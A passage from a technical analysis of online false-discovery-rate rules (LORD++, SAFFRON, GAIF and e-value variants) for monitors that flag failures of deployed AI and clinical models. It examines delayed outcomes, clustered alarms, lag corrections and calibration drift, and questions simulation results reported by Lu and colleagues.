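An operator can avoid this loss by starting the weights when the outcome arrives, as the previous section suggested. Let a_j be the first case the monitor tests after the outcome of case j arrives. The repaired update is:

α_t = (LORD++ threshold for case t) + (sum of γ_(t−a_j+1) × α_j over confirmed failures j)

This update still satisfies the definition of a GAIF rule. The refund for case j never exceeds its charge, and it starts only once the operator knows that case j was a failure. By then, the GAIF estimate no longer includes that charge. The mFDR guarantee therefore holds under the same p-value condition as before. FDR control also needs monotone thresholds. The repaired update is monotone if the arrival times are fixed in advance, because an extra alarm or confirmed failure never lowers later thresholds.

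The threshold can stop being monotone when alarms affect arrival times. Suppose reviewers check flagged cases within a day and learn about the rest after a month. An alarm then starts the refund earlier, so by the second month the refund is multiplied by smaller weights and the threshold is lower than it would have been without the alarm. The published update doesn't have this problem, since early arrival only adds terms to it. *Package 'onlineFDR'* (Robertson, Liou and colleagues, 2026), the manual for an R package that implements these rules, states that FDR control similarly requires decision times that don't depend on the p-values for a version of LOND in which tests overlap in time.

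The operator can restore monotonicity by starting every refund a fixed number of tests after its case, for example 30,000, even if the outcome arrives sooner. If the outcome arrives later, the refund loses the weights it missed. This works as long as an alarm never delays an outcome or prevents it from arriving.

Lu and colleagues already use the same idea to handle p-values that depend on their neighbours. LORD-dep, a rule listed in their appendix, delays the reward for each alarm by a set number of tests, then starts the weights from the beginning.

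With the repair, a delay postpones the extra budget instead of eliminating it. The operator can't spend a refund again until its outcome arrives, so the multiplier grows slowly. If 90% of outputs are good, outcomes take a month and the number of releases stays constant, spending reaches 1.9 times the LORD++ level in the second month, 2.7 times in the third and about 7 times after a year. In the running example, the multiplier never exceeds about 1.02, but that still means one more failure every two or three weeks instead of one every 30 years.

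### The LORD++ baseline

In the power table, GAIF caught 26.6% of non-null cases at d = 100 and LORD++ only 7.1%. Refunds can't explain that gap, because they add at most 4% to spending at this delay, so the gap may not show that outcomes help. Refunds explain the difference in FDR even less well when 10% of cases are non-null. GAIF then had an FDR of 4.1% and LORD++ had 0.1%, although refunds add less than 0.5% to spending.

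Different tuning probably explains most of it. Lu and colleagues ran LORD++ with "default parameters". In the package that Robertson and colleagues describe, LORD++ starts with a tenth of the target, whereas GAIF started with half. The package's default weights for LORD++ are the flatter ones that Javanmard and Montanari derived, according to the documentation on Bioconductor, a repository of open-source software for biology. With a target of 0.1, the two sets of parameters compare as follows:

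| | LORD++ package defaults | GAIF in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| First threshold | 0.0005 | 0.022 |
| Share of starting budget spent in 1,000 tests without an alarm | 30% | 99% |

These parameters predict the FDRs quite well. When alarms are rare, most of the FDR comes from runs whose first alarm is false. The chance of a false first alarm is at most the starting budget spent on normal cases, which is about 4.4% for GAIF and 0.3% for LORD++.

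The results for LORD++ also vary across three experiments where they should be about the same. LORD++ ignores outcomes, so it should perform equally well whether they are instant, delayed or available only for alarms. With 80% non-null cases, its power was 9.0%, 7.1% and 6.6% respectively, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. SAFFRON's power stayed between 58.4% and 58.8%. Lu and colleagues may therefore have changed the LORD++ parameters between experiments.

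GAIF at d = 100 is a better baseline because it uses the same parameters as GAIF at shorter delays and gets almost no refunds. With 80% non-null cases, power rose from about 27% at this baseline to about 33% when outcomes arrived ten tests late and 78% when they arrived instantly. Instant outcomes still help a lot, but they multiply power by about three rather than eleven.

SAFFRON looks like a fair baseline for Adaptive GAIF in this simulation. The two rules have the same default weights and, as expected, give nearly identical results at d = 100. SAFFRON looks less fair as a baseline in a second simulation, where Lu and colleagues drew the non-null p-values from a Beta(0.5, 4) distribution. Only about 2% of those p-values exceed 0.5, so with 10% non-null cases, refunds could add only about half a percent to the budget. That seems too little to explain why Adaptive GAIF caught 1.7% of the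 non-null cases and SAFFRON 0.8%.

The absolute power figures also need caution. With instant outcomes and half of cases non-null, the FDR and power of GAIF imply that about 3.4% of normal cases triggered an alarm. At a constant threshold of 0.034, a monitor would catch about 68% of failures under the bell curves that Lu and colleagues describe, twice what they report. The same calculation for the Beta simulation gives 38%, close to the reported 33%, and varying thresholds could explain the gap. The bell-curve results fit a signal of about 1.4 standard deviations better than the stated average of 2.5. A figure caption for the same scenario gives the signal as 2.

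Lu and colleagues have published their code, so an operator can rerun LORD++ with GAIF's starting budget and weights, then compare the two methods to measure how much the refunds contribute.

### When only alarms get outcomes

GAIF appears to lose very little power when it receives only the outcomes of alarms. With instant outcomes and 80% non-null cases, Lu and colleagues report a power of 76.5% with alarm-only feedback and about 77% with feedback on every case. With half of cases non-null, the figures are 31.3% and 33.5%.

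These results are hard to reconcile with GAIF's own spending limit. Take the average run with 80% non-null cases, which has 800 failures and 200 normal cases:

1. The rule catches 612 failures and misses 188. The reported FDR of 8.6% implies about 58 false alarms, so there are 670 alarms in all.
2. With a target of 0.1, the budget for normal cases and unconfirmed failures is 67.
3. To produce 58 false alarms from 200 normal cases, the average threshold must be about 0.29, and the charges for those cases add up to 58.
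4. The 188 missed failures never get an outcome, so they keep their charges. At the same average threshold, they add another 54.

The total is 112, over the limit of 67. Missed failures tend to come at lower thresholds, but those thresholds would have to average 0.05 for the total to fit within the limit. This may be because the simulation also gave GAIF the outcomes of missed failures.

If the signal is about 1.4 standard deviations, the balance calculation suggests that GAIF would catch only about a third of failures if it received outcomes only for alarms. An operator whose reviewers check only alarms should therefore expect a benefit much closer to that of LORD++ than GAIF with full outcomes.

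### Results on real data

Lu and colleagues also tested the rules on four public datasets, with a target of 0.3 and no delay. The tasks were to select job candidates who would pass an interview, people with diabetes, people with high incomes, and aerofoil measurements with high sound pressure. Each run had 1,000 test cases.

| Power | Candidates | Diabetes | Income | Aerofoil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
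| Share of non-null cases | 69% | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| GAIF | 30.8% | 16.3% | 12.6% | 68.4% |
| Adaptive GAIF | 18.1% | 12.1% | 15.1% | 49.9% |
| SAFFRON | 0.1% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 13.6% |
| LORD++ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Safe GAIF | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Safe Adaptive GAIF | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

The FDR stayed below the target for every rule. As in the simulations, plain GAIF did better than Adaptive GAIF when at least half of the cases were non-null, and worse when a quarter were. The safe versions, the only ones here with a proof for p-values from a growing calibration set, found fewer than 1 in 100 of the non-null cases. None of the datasets had a failure rate near 2%.

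GAIF also used outcomes to choose between models, which explains part of the gap between it and the other rules. Lu and colleagues trained three models on each dataset: a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine. Before each test, the GAIF versions chose the model that had recently given the smallest p-values to confirmed non-null cases. SAFFRON and LORD++ used a model picked at random for each case.

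In a separate simulation, the share of non-null cases varied between 0 and 50%, and the target false alarm share was 0.05. SAFFRON had a power of 28.0%, and Adaptive GAIF with randomly chosen models had 28.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Choosing the models by outcomes raised Adaptive GAIF's power to 42.1%. So nearly all of the improvement in this simulation came from better scores, and refunds added almost nothing.

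Even that improvement depends on a weak comparison, since few operators would pick a model at random for every case. In another experiment with a similar stream, Lu and colleagues compared model selection with using the same random forest throughout:

| Adaptive GAIF with | Power | Time for 300 tests |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed random forest | 82.9% | 0.6 seconds |
| Choice among three models | 83.7% | 0.6 seconds |
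| Random forest retrained before every test | 86.6% | 122 seconds |

The standard errors are about 3 percentage points, so the choice of model made no measurable difference. Retraining may have helped a little, but it took almost 200 times as long.

For rare failures, choosing or improving the score is still a more promising use of late outcomes than refunds. In the running example, a month of outcomes includes about 600 confirmed failures, enough to tell whether one score is clearly better than another. But the memory has to be much longer than in these experiments. On the real datasets, Lu and colleagues multiplied the weight of past outcomes by 0.9 with each new test, so the memory covered about ten cases. At a 2% failure rate, ten cases contain 0.2 failures on average. To average over a month of failures, the operator would need a factor of about 0.99997.

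## When alarms come in clusters

LORD++, SAFFRON and GAIF control the FDR if the p-values of normal cases are independent of one another and of the failures' p-values. Deployed systems often violate this condition. If a laboratory's data feed starts sending results in the wrong unit, every patient in the feed looks unusual for a few hours, including those the hospital's model still gets right. A software release can change the style of every AI-written report overnight, and one customer can send forty nearly identical requests in an afternoon.

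The guarantee holds when only the failures cluster, because the proofs allow failures to fall anywhere in the stream. It can break when normal cases look suspicious together, or when they look suspicious because of something they share with a nearby failure.

### Where the proofs need independence

Both GAIF proofs require a normal case's p-value to stay valid given earlier alarms and outcomes. In a cluster, an alarm makes the next case more likely to have a small p-value and also causes the rule to raise the threshold.

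Suppose normal cases come in blocks of ten, and the scores within a block follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8. With a target of 0.1 and weights proportional to j^(−1.6), the threshold for the first case is 0.022. If that case triggers a false alarm, the threshold for the second case is 0.029. The rule counts 0.029 against the budget for the second test, but the chance that the second case also triggers a false alarm is about 50%. Each further false alarm adds 0.1 to the budget while cases from the same block are still arriving.

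The damage depends on the weights. Steep weights such as j^(−1.6) put most of each reward on the next few cases, which are most likely to share a cause with the alarm. If the operator spreads each reward evenly over 10,000 cases, one alarm raises the next threshold by only 0.00001, or about 2% at the balance level in the running example. False alarms still come in bunches, but their expected number hardly changes. No theorem covers this, but flat weights are an easy precaution for an operator who can't tell which cases share a cause.

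In a stream without failures, clusters can't raise the FDR of LORD++ or GAIF above the starting budget s_0. The thresholds before the first alarm don't depend on the data and add up to at most s_0, so the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most s_0 under any dependence. This bound doesn't apply to the mFDR, so if 5% of streams contain a run of 20 false alarms and the rest contain none, the FDR is 5% but the mFDR is about 51%.

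### A simulation with blocks of ten

Lu and colleagues simulated clusters of this kind, with 1,000 tests in blocks of ten, a correlation of 0.8 within each block and a target of 0.1. They chose the non-null cases at random, so a block could contain both null and non-null cases, and shifted the non-null scores by two standard deviations. Every outcome arrived before the next test. The lag-corrected rules in the table, explained below, set the threshold without using recent alarms.

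| Rule | FDR, 10% non-null | FDR, 20% | FDR, 50% | FDR, 80% | Power, 20% non-null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFFRON | 27.0% | 31.2% | 19.1% | 8.5% | 41.6% |
| Adaptive GAIF | 27.0% | 31.2% | 19.1% | 8.5% | 41.6% |
| GAIF | 15.6% | 17.7% | 10.5% | 7.1% | 34.7% |
| LORD++ | 3.4% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 12.8% |
| Lag-corrected SAFFRON | 3.6% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 23.6% |
| Lag-corrected Adaptive GAIF | 3.1% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 27.0% |
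| Lag-corrected GAIF | 3.0% | 2.9% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 23.4% |

When 20% of cases were non-null, SAFFRON's false alarm share was three times the target. SAFFRON's threshold doesn't fall after p-values of 0.5 or less, so it stays high throughout a block of normal cases that all look somewhat suspicious. That probably explains why SAFFRON did worse than GAIF.

GAIF received each outcome immediately but still overshot the target, because it keeps the reward for an alarm even after that alarm is confirmed false. Adaptive GAIF did no better than SAFFRON.

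LORD++ stayed well below the target, but this is weak evidence that it tolerates clusters because, as in the other simulations, it probably ran with a smaller starting budget and flatter weights than GAIF.

The correction lowered Adaptive GAIF's FDR from 31.2% to 3.5% and its power from 41.6% to 27.0%. Some of the lost power was illegitimate, because the uncorrected rule used rewards from false alarms. But an FDR of 3.5% is far below the 10% the operator allows, so the correction is stricter than necessary here.

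The simulation doesn't include failure rates near 2%, and its blocks have a known size. Real incidents vary in length, which makes the correction harder to set.

### Ignoring recent alarms

The corrected rules assume local dependence. This means that for some number L, called the lag, the p-value of each case may depend in any way on the p-values of the L cases just before it but is independent of all earlier p-values.

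*Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses* gives an example of how even harmless-looking information can make a p-value invalid. Suppose two tests use the same measurement to examine opposite claims, so that the second p-value is 1 minus the first. The second p-value is valid if we ignore the first test's result. But if the first test has a threshold of 0.05 and triggers no alarm, the second p-value must be below 0.95, which raises its chance of being 0.05 or less from 5% to 5.3%.

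The lag-corrected rules do exactly that. When they set α_t, they leave out the alarms on the last L cases but still count the charges for those cases:

(total charges up to case t) / max(number of alarms up to case t − L − 1, 1) ≤ α

The threshold then depends only on information unrelated to p_t, so a normal case triggers an alarm with probability at most α_t. An alarm earns its usual reward once it is more than L tests old.

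SAFFRON also has to ignore recent p-values, which it would normally use to lower its estimate of false alarms. At λ = 0.5, the corrected version therefore adds twice the threshold to that estimate for each of the last L cases, however small their p-values are.

Lu and colleagues extend the correction to GAIF by also leaving out refunds for the last L cases. This changes nothing when delays are long, because the operator doesn't know those outcomes yet. In the running example, outcomes arrive 30,000 tests late, so only the rewards for alarms need correcting unless L exceeds 30,000.

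Lu and colleagues prove mFDR control for the corrected versions of GAIF. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (Fisher, 2021) proves full FDR control for LORD and SAFFRON if the dependence is also positive in the PRDS sense and smaller p-values never reduce the number of alarms. The result also covers some monitors whose stopping time depends on the data, such as those that stop after a set number of alarms.

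Fisher also shows why ignoring information is hard to avoid. If a continuous p-value is valid given the information used to set its threshold but still depends on that information, another valid p-value exists that doesn't depend on it and is strictly more powerful. An operator therefore has to leave related alarms out when setting the threshold or accept p-values that are less powerful than they could be.

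### Choosing the lag

The lag has to cover the longest stretch of the stream over which one cause can affect normal cases. In the running example, a faulty feed that engineers repair within four hours spans about 170 tests, and a release that stays in use for two weeks spans 14,000. The lag depends on the distance between related cases, not their number. If one customer sends ten similar requests spread over a day, the lag must be about 1,000, even though 990 of those tests have nothing to do with that customer. Because traffic varies, the operator should convert hours into tests using the rate at the busiest time of day.

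A team can check its choice on cases confirmed as normal:

1. List the p-values of all cases in the order the monitor tested them, and keep only the confirmed normal cases, with their positions.
2. For each lag k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, pair up the normal cases that are exactly k tests apart.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two p-values in each pair.
4. Compare it with about 2/√(number of pairs), the size that chance alone would rarely exceed.
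5. Set L to at least the largest lag at which the correlation is still clearly above that level.

For normal cases in the blocks that Lu and colleagues simulated, the expected result is:

| Lag k | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of p-values | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0 |

The correlation falls steadily with distance because fewer pairs lie in the same block. The right lag is 9. In the running example, a month of outcomes gives about 28,800 pairs at each lag, so correlations above roughly 0.012 are unlikely to arise by chance.

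This check can miss rare clusters. If only 1% of normal cases come in such blocks, the correlation at lag 1 is about 0.007, too small to distinguish from noise. The team should also pair up cases that share a user, a data source or a software version, however far apart they are in the stream. Among pairs from the same block, the correlation would be 0.79 and easy to see. A correlation that persists at every lag probably comes from drift. A sliding calibration window can also make neighbouring p-values depend on each other.

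Feedback on alarms alone is not enough, because the only confirmed normal cases are then false alarms. An operator who pays experts to read 100 other cases a day should choose ten runs of ten consecutive cases instead of 100 scattered ones. Runs give about 90 pairs of consecutive cases (lag 1) a day, compared with about ten from scattered cases. After a month, the noise level is about 0.04 with runs and 0.12 with scattered cases. Longer lags require pairs of cases further apart, so some runs should be spaced to provide them.

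A lag that is too short can do as much harm as having no lag. Suppose the operator sets L = 4 for blocks of ten, and case 1 triggers a false alarm. The rule ignores that alarm for cases 2 to 5, then gives the largest part of the reward to case 6, which is in the same block. The threshold for case 6 is 0.023, but its chance of a false alarm is about 44%.

A lag that is too long reduces power, because the monitor must spend budget on tests before it receives the rewards. At the balance level in the running example, a lag of 1,000 holds back the rewards of about 4.5 alarms, and a lag of 14,000 holds back the rewards of about 63. With flat weights, this is mostly a problem at the start, when the monitor must run on its starting budget for the length of the lag. If the lag is as long as the whole stream, no reward arrives and the rule becomes a fixed budget. Most operators are safer setting the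 lag too long than too short.

The theorems require the operator to fix the lags in advance, but the lag may change from case to case as long as it never grows by more than one at a time. For example, if cases come in daily batches that are independent of each other, the lag can start at zero each morning and grow by one with every test. The test for Tuesday's first case can then use all of Monday's alarms, which a constant lag of 1,000 would exclude. The batches are no longer independent if an incident runs past midnight.

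If decisions can wait until the end of a batch, the monitor can also test the whole batch at once. According to *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, batch methods have more power than fully online ones. The standard batch methods require independent p-values, but one version allows positive dependence.

### One test per cluster

When the operator can identify clusters, a simpler remedy is to test each cluster once, with the null hypothesis that every case in it is normal. For a cluster of m cases, a valid p-value is m times the smallest p-value in the cluster, capped at 1. This works under any dependence within the cluster, because the chance that at least one of m normal cases has a p-value of u/m or less is at most m × u/m = u.

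If the monitor fixes the threshold u and the maximum group size m when the group starts, it can raise an alarm as soon as one case has a p-value of u/m or less, without waiting for the group to be complete. When groups overlap in time, the threshold for a new group should depend only on groups that have already finished.

Grouping reduces power only slightly in the running example. With groups of ten and failures scattered at random, about 18% of groups contain a failure. This higher share of non-null tests almost makes up for dividing the threshold by ten. By the same balance calculation as before, the threshold for each case would be about 0.00038 instead of 0.00045, and the monitor would catch about 19% of failures instead of 20%. If failures fill whole groups, the monitor has up to ten chances to flag each failing group.

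LORD++ also adds only one reward per group. Ten false alarms from one broken feed would add about 1.0 to its budget if counted separately, but a single group alarm adds 0.1.

A disadvantage of grouping is that the FDR now counts groups instead of individual cases. An alarm is correct if at least one case in the group is a failure, so reviewers may still read several normal cases to find it. The groups must also be independent of one another. Grouping by customer doesn't help when a faulty feed affects every customer at once, and the operator then needs a lag as well.

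An operator who can recognise most clusters should group those cases first, then run the lag check on the group p-values to see what dependence remains.

### Rules based on e-values

Dependence between cases can outlast any practical lag, as when a customer returns months later with the same unusual requests. E-value rules don't need a lag, but they differ in how much dependence they allow. Some require only that a normal case's e-value average at most 1 over all possible streams, while others require its expected value to be at most 1 given what has already happened.

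| Rule | Condition on the e-values of normal cases | Uses outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| e-LOND | expected value at most 1, with any dependence | no |
| e-LORD and e-SAFFRON | expected value at most 1 given earlier alarms | no |
| e-GAIF | expected value at most 1 given earlier alarms and known outcomes | yes |
| Adaptive e-GAIF | as for e-GAIF, and also given which earlier e-values were below 1/λ | yes |

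All these rules control the full FDR under the stated conditions. *Online multiple testing with e-values* introduced e-LOND, and Lu and colleagues added the versions with feedback.

The conditional rules don't solve the problem of clusters. An e-value that equals 20 when a normal case scores in the top 5%, and zero otherwise, has an expected value of 1. But if the previous case in the same simulated block scored in the top 5%, the next one has about a 50% chance of doing so too, which raises the expected e-value to about 10. The guarantees for e-LORD and e-GAIF then no longer apply.

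These rules do remove the other independence assumption in the FDR proof, which concerns the total number of alarms. Under LORD++, later alarms make earlier tests cheaper, even though many of them may be false if alarms are positively correlated. The rules in *e-GAI* avoid this with fixed charges:

sum of α_j / (R(j − 1) + 1) over all tests so far ≤ α

Here R(j − 1) is the number of alarms before case j. The method also works with p-values that are valid given earlier alarms, so an operator doesn't have to convert them. The same proof holds under local dependence if both the threshold and the alarm count leave out the last L cases. An operator who knows the lag L can therefore get full FDR control even when the dependence isn't positive.

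With this protection, the charges at the balance level in the running example would use up the whole budget of 0.1 after about 380 tests, so the threshold would have to fall. e-GAIF removes the charges for confirmed failures from the sum, but this barely helps when failures are rare.

For dependence of any kind, the remaining options are e-LOND and the stricter version of LOND for p-values described earlier. e-LOND applies LOND's threshold to e-values. With weights spread evenly over 30,000 cases and a target of 0.1, the first alarm needs an e-value of at least 300,000. Lu and colleagues found that using outcomes to give true alarms more weight can't improve e-LOND, for the same reason it can't improve LOND.

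In their comparison, e-LOND was "highly conservative", probably mostly because of the e-value they chose. Their calibration set started with 50 normal cases, and the e-value was positive only for roughly the top 5% of scores and could never be much higher than 25. With the weights they use throughout, the first alarm needs an e-value of about 23 on case 1 and about 69 on case 2, so the rule could raise at most one alarm, on the first case. An operator who wants to use e-LOND needs e-values that can grow much larger, which requires a much larger calibration set.

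Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, developed versions of e-LOND that never raise fewer alarms and sometimes raise more, still under any dependence. They also control a stricter measure, the expected value of the highest FDP that the stream ever reaches. Their closed e-LOND works as follows:

1. Consider every possible set S of earlier cases that might all be normal, together with the current case.
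2. Combine the e-values in each set into a weighted sum, E_S. The weights follow the order of cases within the set, so the first case in the set gets γ_1, the second γ_2 and so on.
3. Work out what the FDP would be if the cases in S were exactly the normal ones.
4. Raise the new alarm only if that FDP is at most α × E_S for every set.

Strong evidence from earlier cases can thus make later alarms easier to raise. Suppose the target is 0.1 and case 1 has an e-value just high enough for an alarm. With weights of j^(−1.6), e-LOND then needs an e-value of about 35 to raise an alarm on case 2, while closed e-LOND needs only about 11.

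Checking every set directly would take too long. A shortcut reduces the work for case t to the order of t² steps, which is still about 900 million for case 30,000. Xu and colleagues also offer donation e-LOND, which takes only on the order of log t steps and still improves on e-LOND. They improve the stricter version of LOND in the same two ways. For operators who can use late alarms, they also improve online e-BH. This procedure comes from *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* and is the e-value counterpart of the online Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

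Closed e-LOND helps least when failures are rare. If 99% of earlier cases have e-values of zero, the set containing just those cases limits the new threshold. With weights of j^(−1.6), the new threshold is then less than 2% higher than e-LOND's after the same alarms, so a long quiet period still leaves the monitor almost unable to raise an alarm.

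## When normal cases change after calibration

A cluster makes normal cases look suspicious for a few hours or days. Drift is a lasting change that can make the whole calibration set outdated. Its effect on the guarantee depends on whether it changes how often the system fails, what its failures look like, or what its normal cases look like.

### Which kinds of drift break the guarantee

The guarantee still holds if the failures change. The proofs allow any number of failures anywhere in the stream, and Lu and colleagues assume exchangeability only for normal cases. If failures become rarer or harder to spot, the monitor misses more of them, but the false alarm share stays within the target. In their earlier simulation with a varying share of non-null cases, the FDR never exceeded the 5% target.

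Changes in the normal cases are more serious. If normal scores rise after calibration, too many normal cases get small p-values, so the p-values are no longer valid.

The table applies the earlier balance calculation to the running example.

| Change | Threshold | Failures caught | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00045 | 20% | 10% |
| Failures fall from 2% to 0.2% of cases | 0.000007 | 3% | 10% |
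| Failures' scores move half a standard deviation towards normal | 0.00008 | 4% | 10% |
| Normal scores move half a standard deviation towards failures | 0.0010 | 28% | 47% |

The last two changes narrow the gap between failures and normal cases by the same amount. When the failures move, the monitor loses most of its power, but its guarantee on the false alarm share still holds. If the normal cases move instead, the monitor catches more failures than before, but nearly half of its alarms are false. After recalibration, it would catch only about 4% of failures in this situation too, because the two groups have become harder to tell apart.

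Even an improvement to the AI system can break the guarantee. Suppose an update fixes half of the failures, so ten cases a day that used to fail are now normal, but the monitor still gives them high scores. With the threshold unchanged, it raises the same 4.5 alarms a day, and about 55% of them are now false.

Normal cases can also change for ordinary reasons. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) mentions a hospital replacing a scanner, a camera lens wearing out and people asking a language model new kinds of questions. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes perform poorly on long inputs and conversations with many turns, so a change in how people use a chatbot may be enough to make a probe less accurate.

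A jump in alarms doesn't show whether the normal cases or the failures have changed. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used early warning system, because nurses reported too many. Its hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new mix of patients could have made the model less accurate. But more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct.

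Moving a monitor to another site can have the same effect as drift. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found that the performance of the model's second version varied widely between institutions. A calibration set from one hospital may therefore be wrong for another from the first day.

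### How false alarms raise the threshold

The 47% in the table is higher than the shift alone would produce, because each false alarm also adds to the budget. In the running example:

1. At a threshold of 0.00045, a case must score 3.32 standard deviations above the old normal average to trigger an alarm. After the shift, that is only 2.82 above the new average, so the chance of a false alarm rises from 0.00045 to 0.0024.
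2. The monitor now raises about 2.4 false alarms and 4.0 true ones a day, so 37% are false.
3. These alarms add 0.64 a day to the budget, but the tests use only 0.45. The threshold rises.
4. It settles at about 0.00104, where the monitor raises 4.9 false alarms and 5.5 true ones a day. The budget earned and the budget spent are then both 1.04 a day.

This is the same rough approximation as before, without refunds. Larger shifts do far more damage:

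| Shift of normal scores, in standard deviations | Threshold | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 14% |
| 0.25 | 0.00058 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.00104 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.0105 | 11 | 94 | 89% |

With a shift of one standard deviation, normal cases initially trigger alarms about 23 times as often as they should. This is well above the factor of ten at which false alarms alone can sustain the budget, as explained earlier. At 15 minutes per alarm, the reviews would take about 26 hours of staff time a day.

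A shift in the other direction makes the monitor raise too few alarms. If normal scores move half a standard deviation away from the failure scores, only about 1.4% of alarms are false, but the monitor catches just 19% of failures. With a fresh calibration set, it could catch about 46%.

### Sliding calibration windows

Lu and colleagues simulated drift in both directions, using streams of 1,000 cases, half of them non-null, and an FDR target of 0.2. Normal cases started two standard deviations from the non-null ones and moved steadily, either two standard deviations further away or closer until both were at the same position. The FDR could exceed the target when the normal cases moved closer. It stayed within the target when they moved away, and the rules became conservative.

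A monitor can adapt to such changes by using a sliding window, which calibrates only on recent normal cases. When Lu and colleagues compared a window covering the latest 200 cases with a growing calibration set, the window produced a larger excess of false alarms. They attribute this to dependence between p-values, because nearby cases share almost the same window, which held only about 100 normal cases.

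That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The lag-corrected version of GAIF brought the FDR back under control but greatly reduced power. This is only weak evidence that dependence was the cause, because the correction lowers thresholds whether or not there is dependence.

A much larger window is more promising. In the running example, the latest 10,200 confirmed normal cases span about ten days, and they are about 35 days old on average because outcomes take a month. If normal scores drift half a standard deviation over six months, the window is always about 0.1 standard deviations out of date, and about 14% of alarms are false. With the original calibration set, the share would reach 47% by the end of the six months. With so many cases in the window, dependence should matter much less than in the simulation, although no theorem covers this.

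A window adjusts too slowly to sudden changes. No case from after the change enters the window for 30 days, and the window then takes about ten more days to fill with new cases.

An operator who uses the corrected p-values described earlier can replace the whole calibration set every month instead. However, each new set has a chance δ of being unlucky, in which case the guarantee does not apply. With δ = 0.1, the chance of at least one unlucky set in a year could be as high as 72%. Choosing δ = 0.01 lowers this to 11%, but each set then needs about 20,500 normal cases, or three weeks of traffic.

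### Reweighting old cases

If only the mix of cases has changed, an operator can keep the old calibration set and give more weight to the kinds of case that have become more common. Let w_i be the frequency of cases like case i among today's normal cases, divided by their frequency at calibration. The weighted conformal p-value is:

p_t = [total weight of calibration cases scoring above S_t + ξ_t × (w_t + total weight of ties)] / (total weight of all calibration cases + w_t)

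For example, suppose that three of the nine calibration scores used earlier (0.62, 0.47 and one of the two 0.31s) came from patients over 80. These patients used to be a third of normal cases and are now two thirds, so each gets a weight of 2 and everyone else gets 0.5. A new patient over 80 with a score of 0.55 and ξ_t = 0.4 has a p-value of (2 + 0.4 × 2)/11, or about 0.25. Without weights it would be 0.14.

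Reweighting needs more calibration data. For a patient over 80, the smallest ordinary p-value doubles, so reaching a threshold of 0.00045 takes about 4,400 normal cases instead of 2,222. Reweighting also works only if normal scores within each age group are distributed as they were during calibration.

Lu and colleagues tested weighted p-values on the aerofoil data with an FDR target of 0.3. They created the drift by resampling the test measurements with chosen probabilities, so they knew the exact weights (oracle weights). With these weights, both safe rules kept the FDR within the target. Without weights, GAIF, Adaptive GAIF and safe Adaptive GAIF all exceeded it. The test shows that correct weights can help, but nobody has proved that combining weighted p-values with these rules controls the FDR.

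In practice, an operator has to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that this failed without warning for three of four safety classifiers. The inputs had so many dimensions that old and new ones were perfectly separable, so every weight fell to the minimum allowed and the equal weights corrected nothing. Reducing the inputs to 32 dimensions helped when the drift was over time. For two of the classifiers, it raised the share of cases whose predicted set of labels included the right one by 20.5 and 33 percentage points. An operator should at least check that the weights differ from one another.

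Exact weighting becomes impractical when the distribution keeps changing. If only the newest case comes from a different distribution, its p-value needs one weight per case. If every case comes from its own distribution, the calculation has to include the likelihood of every order in which the observed scores could have arrived. Ten cases have about 3.6 million possible orders, and 20 have more than two quintillion. The operator would also need to know the distribution of normal scores at every point in time.

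### Checking the p-values of confirmed normal cases

Once outcomes arrive, an operator can test the calibration directly. The p-values of confirmed normal cases should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the running example, a shift of half a standard deviation lowers the average p-value from 0.5 to 0.36. Chance moves the average over a day's 980 normal cases by only about 0.01, so one day of outcomes is enough to reveal the change.

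But those outcomes arrive 30 days late. By then the monitor has raised 70 to 145 false alarms, depending on how quickly its threshold rose. In an ordinary month it raises about 13.

The average p-value can also stay the same after a change that matters. If normal scores become 20% more spread out, the average stays at 0.5, but the chance of a p-value at or below 0.00045 rises to about 0.0028. The operator should therefore also count the confirmed normal cases with p-values at or below the thresholds the monitor uses. In this example, a week of outcomes would contain about 19 such cases instead of three. An unlucky calibration set can also raise the count, so a small excess is only weak evidence that normal cases have changed.

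Both checks need outcomes for all cases or for a random sample. If outcomes arrive only for cases that raised an alarm, every confirmed normal case has a small p-value, whether or not anything has changed.

The scores can give an earlier warning. In the running example, 98% of cases are normal, so the average p-value of all cases would drop from 0.49 to 0.36 on the day of the shift. Failures alone could cause that drop only if they rose to about 31% of cases. A change in the number of very suspicious cases is harder to interpret, because two more a day could be either failures or normal cases. The check also needs a representative baseline. Leong found that a monitor of score distributions raised 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed production traffic unless it was recalibrated on such traffic.

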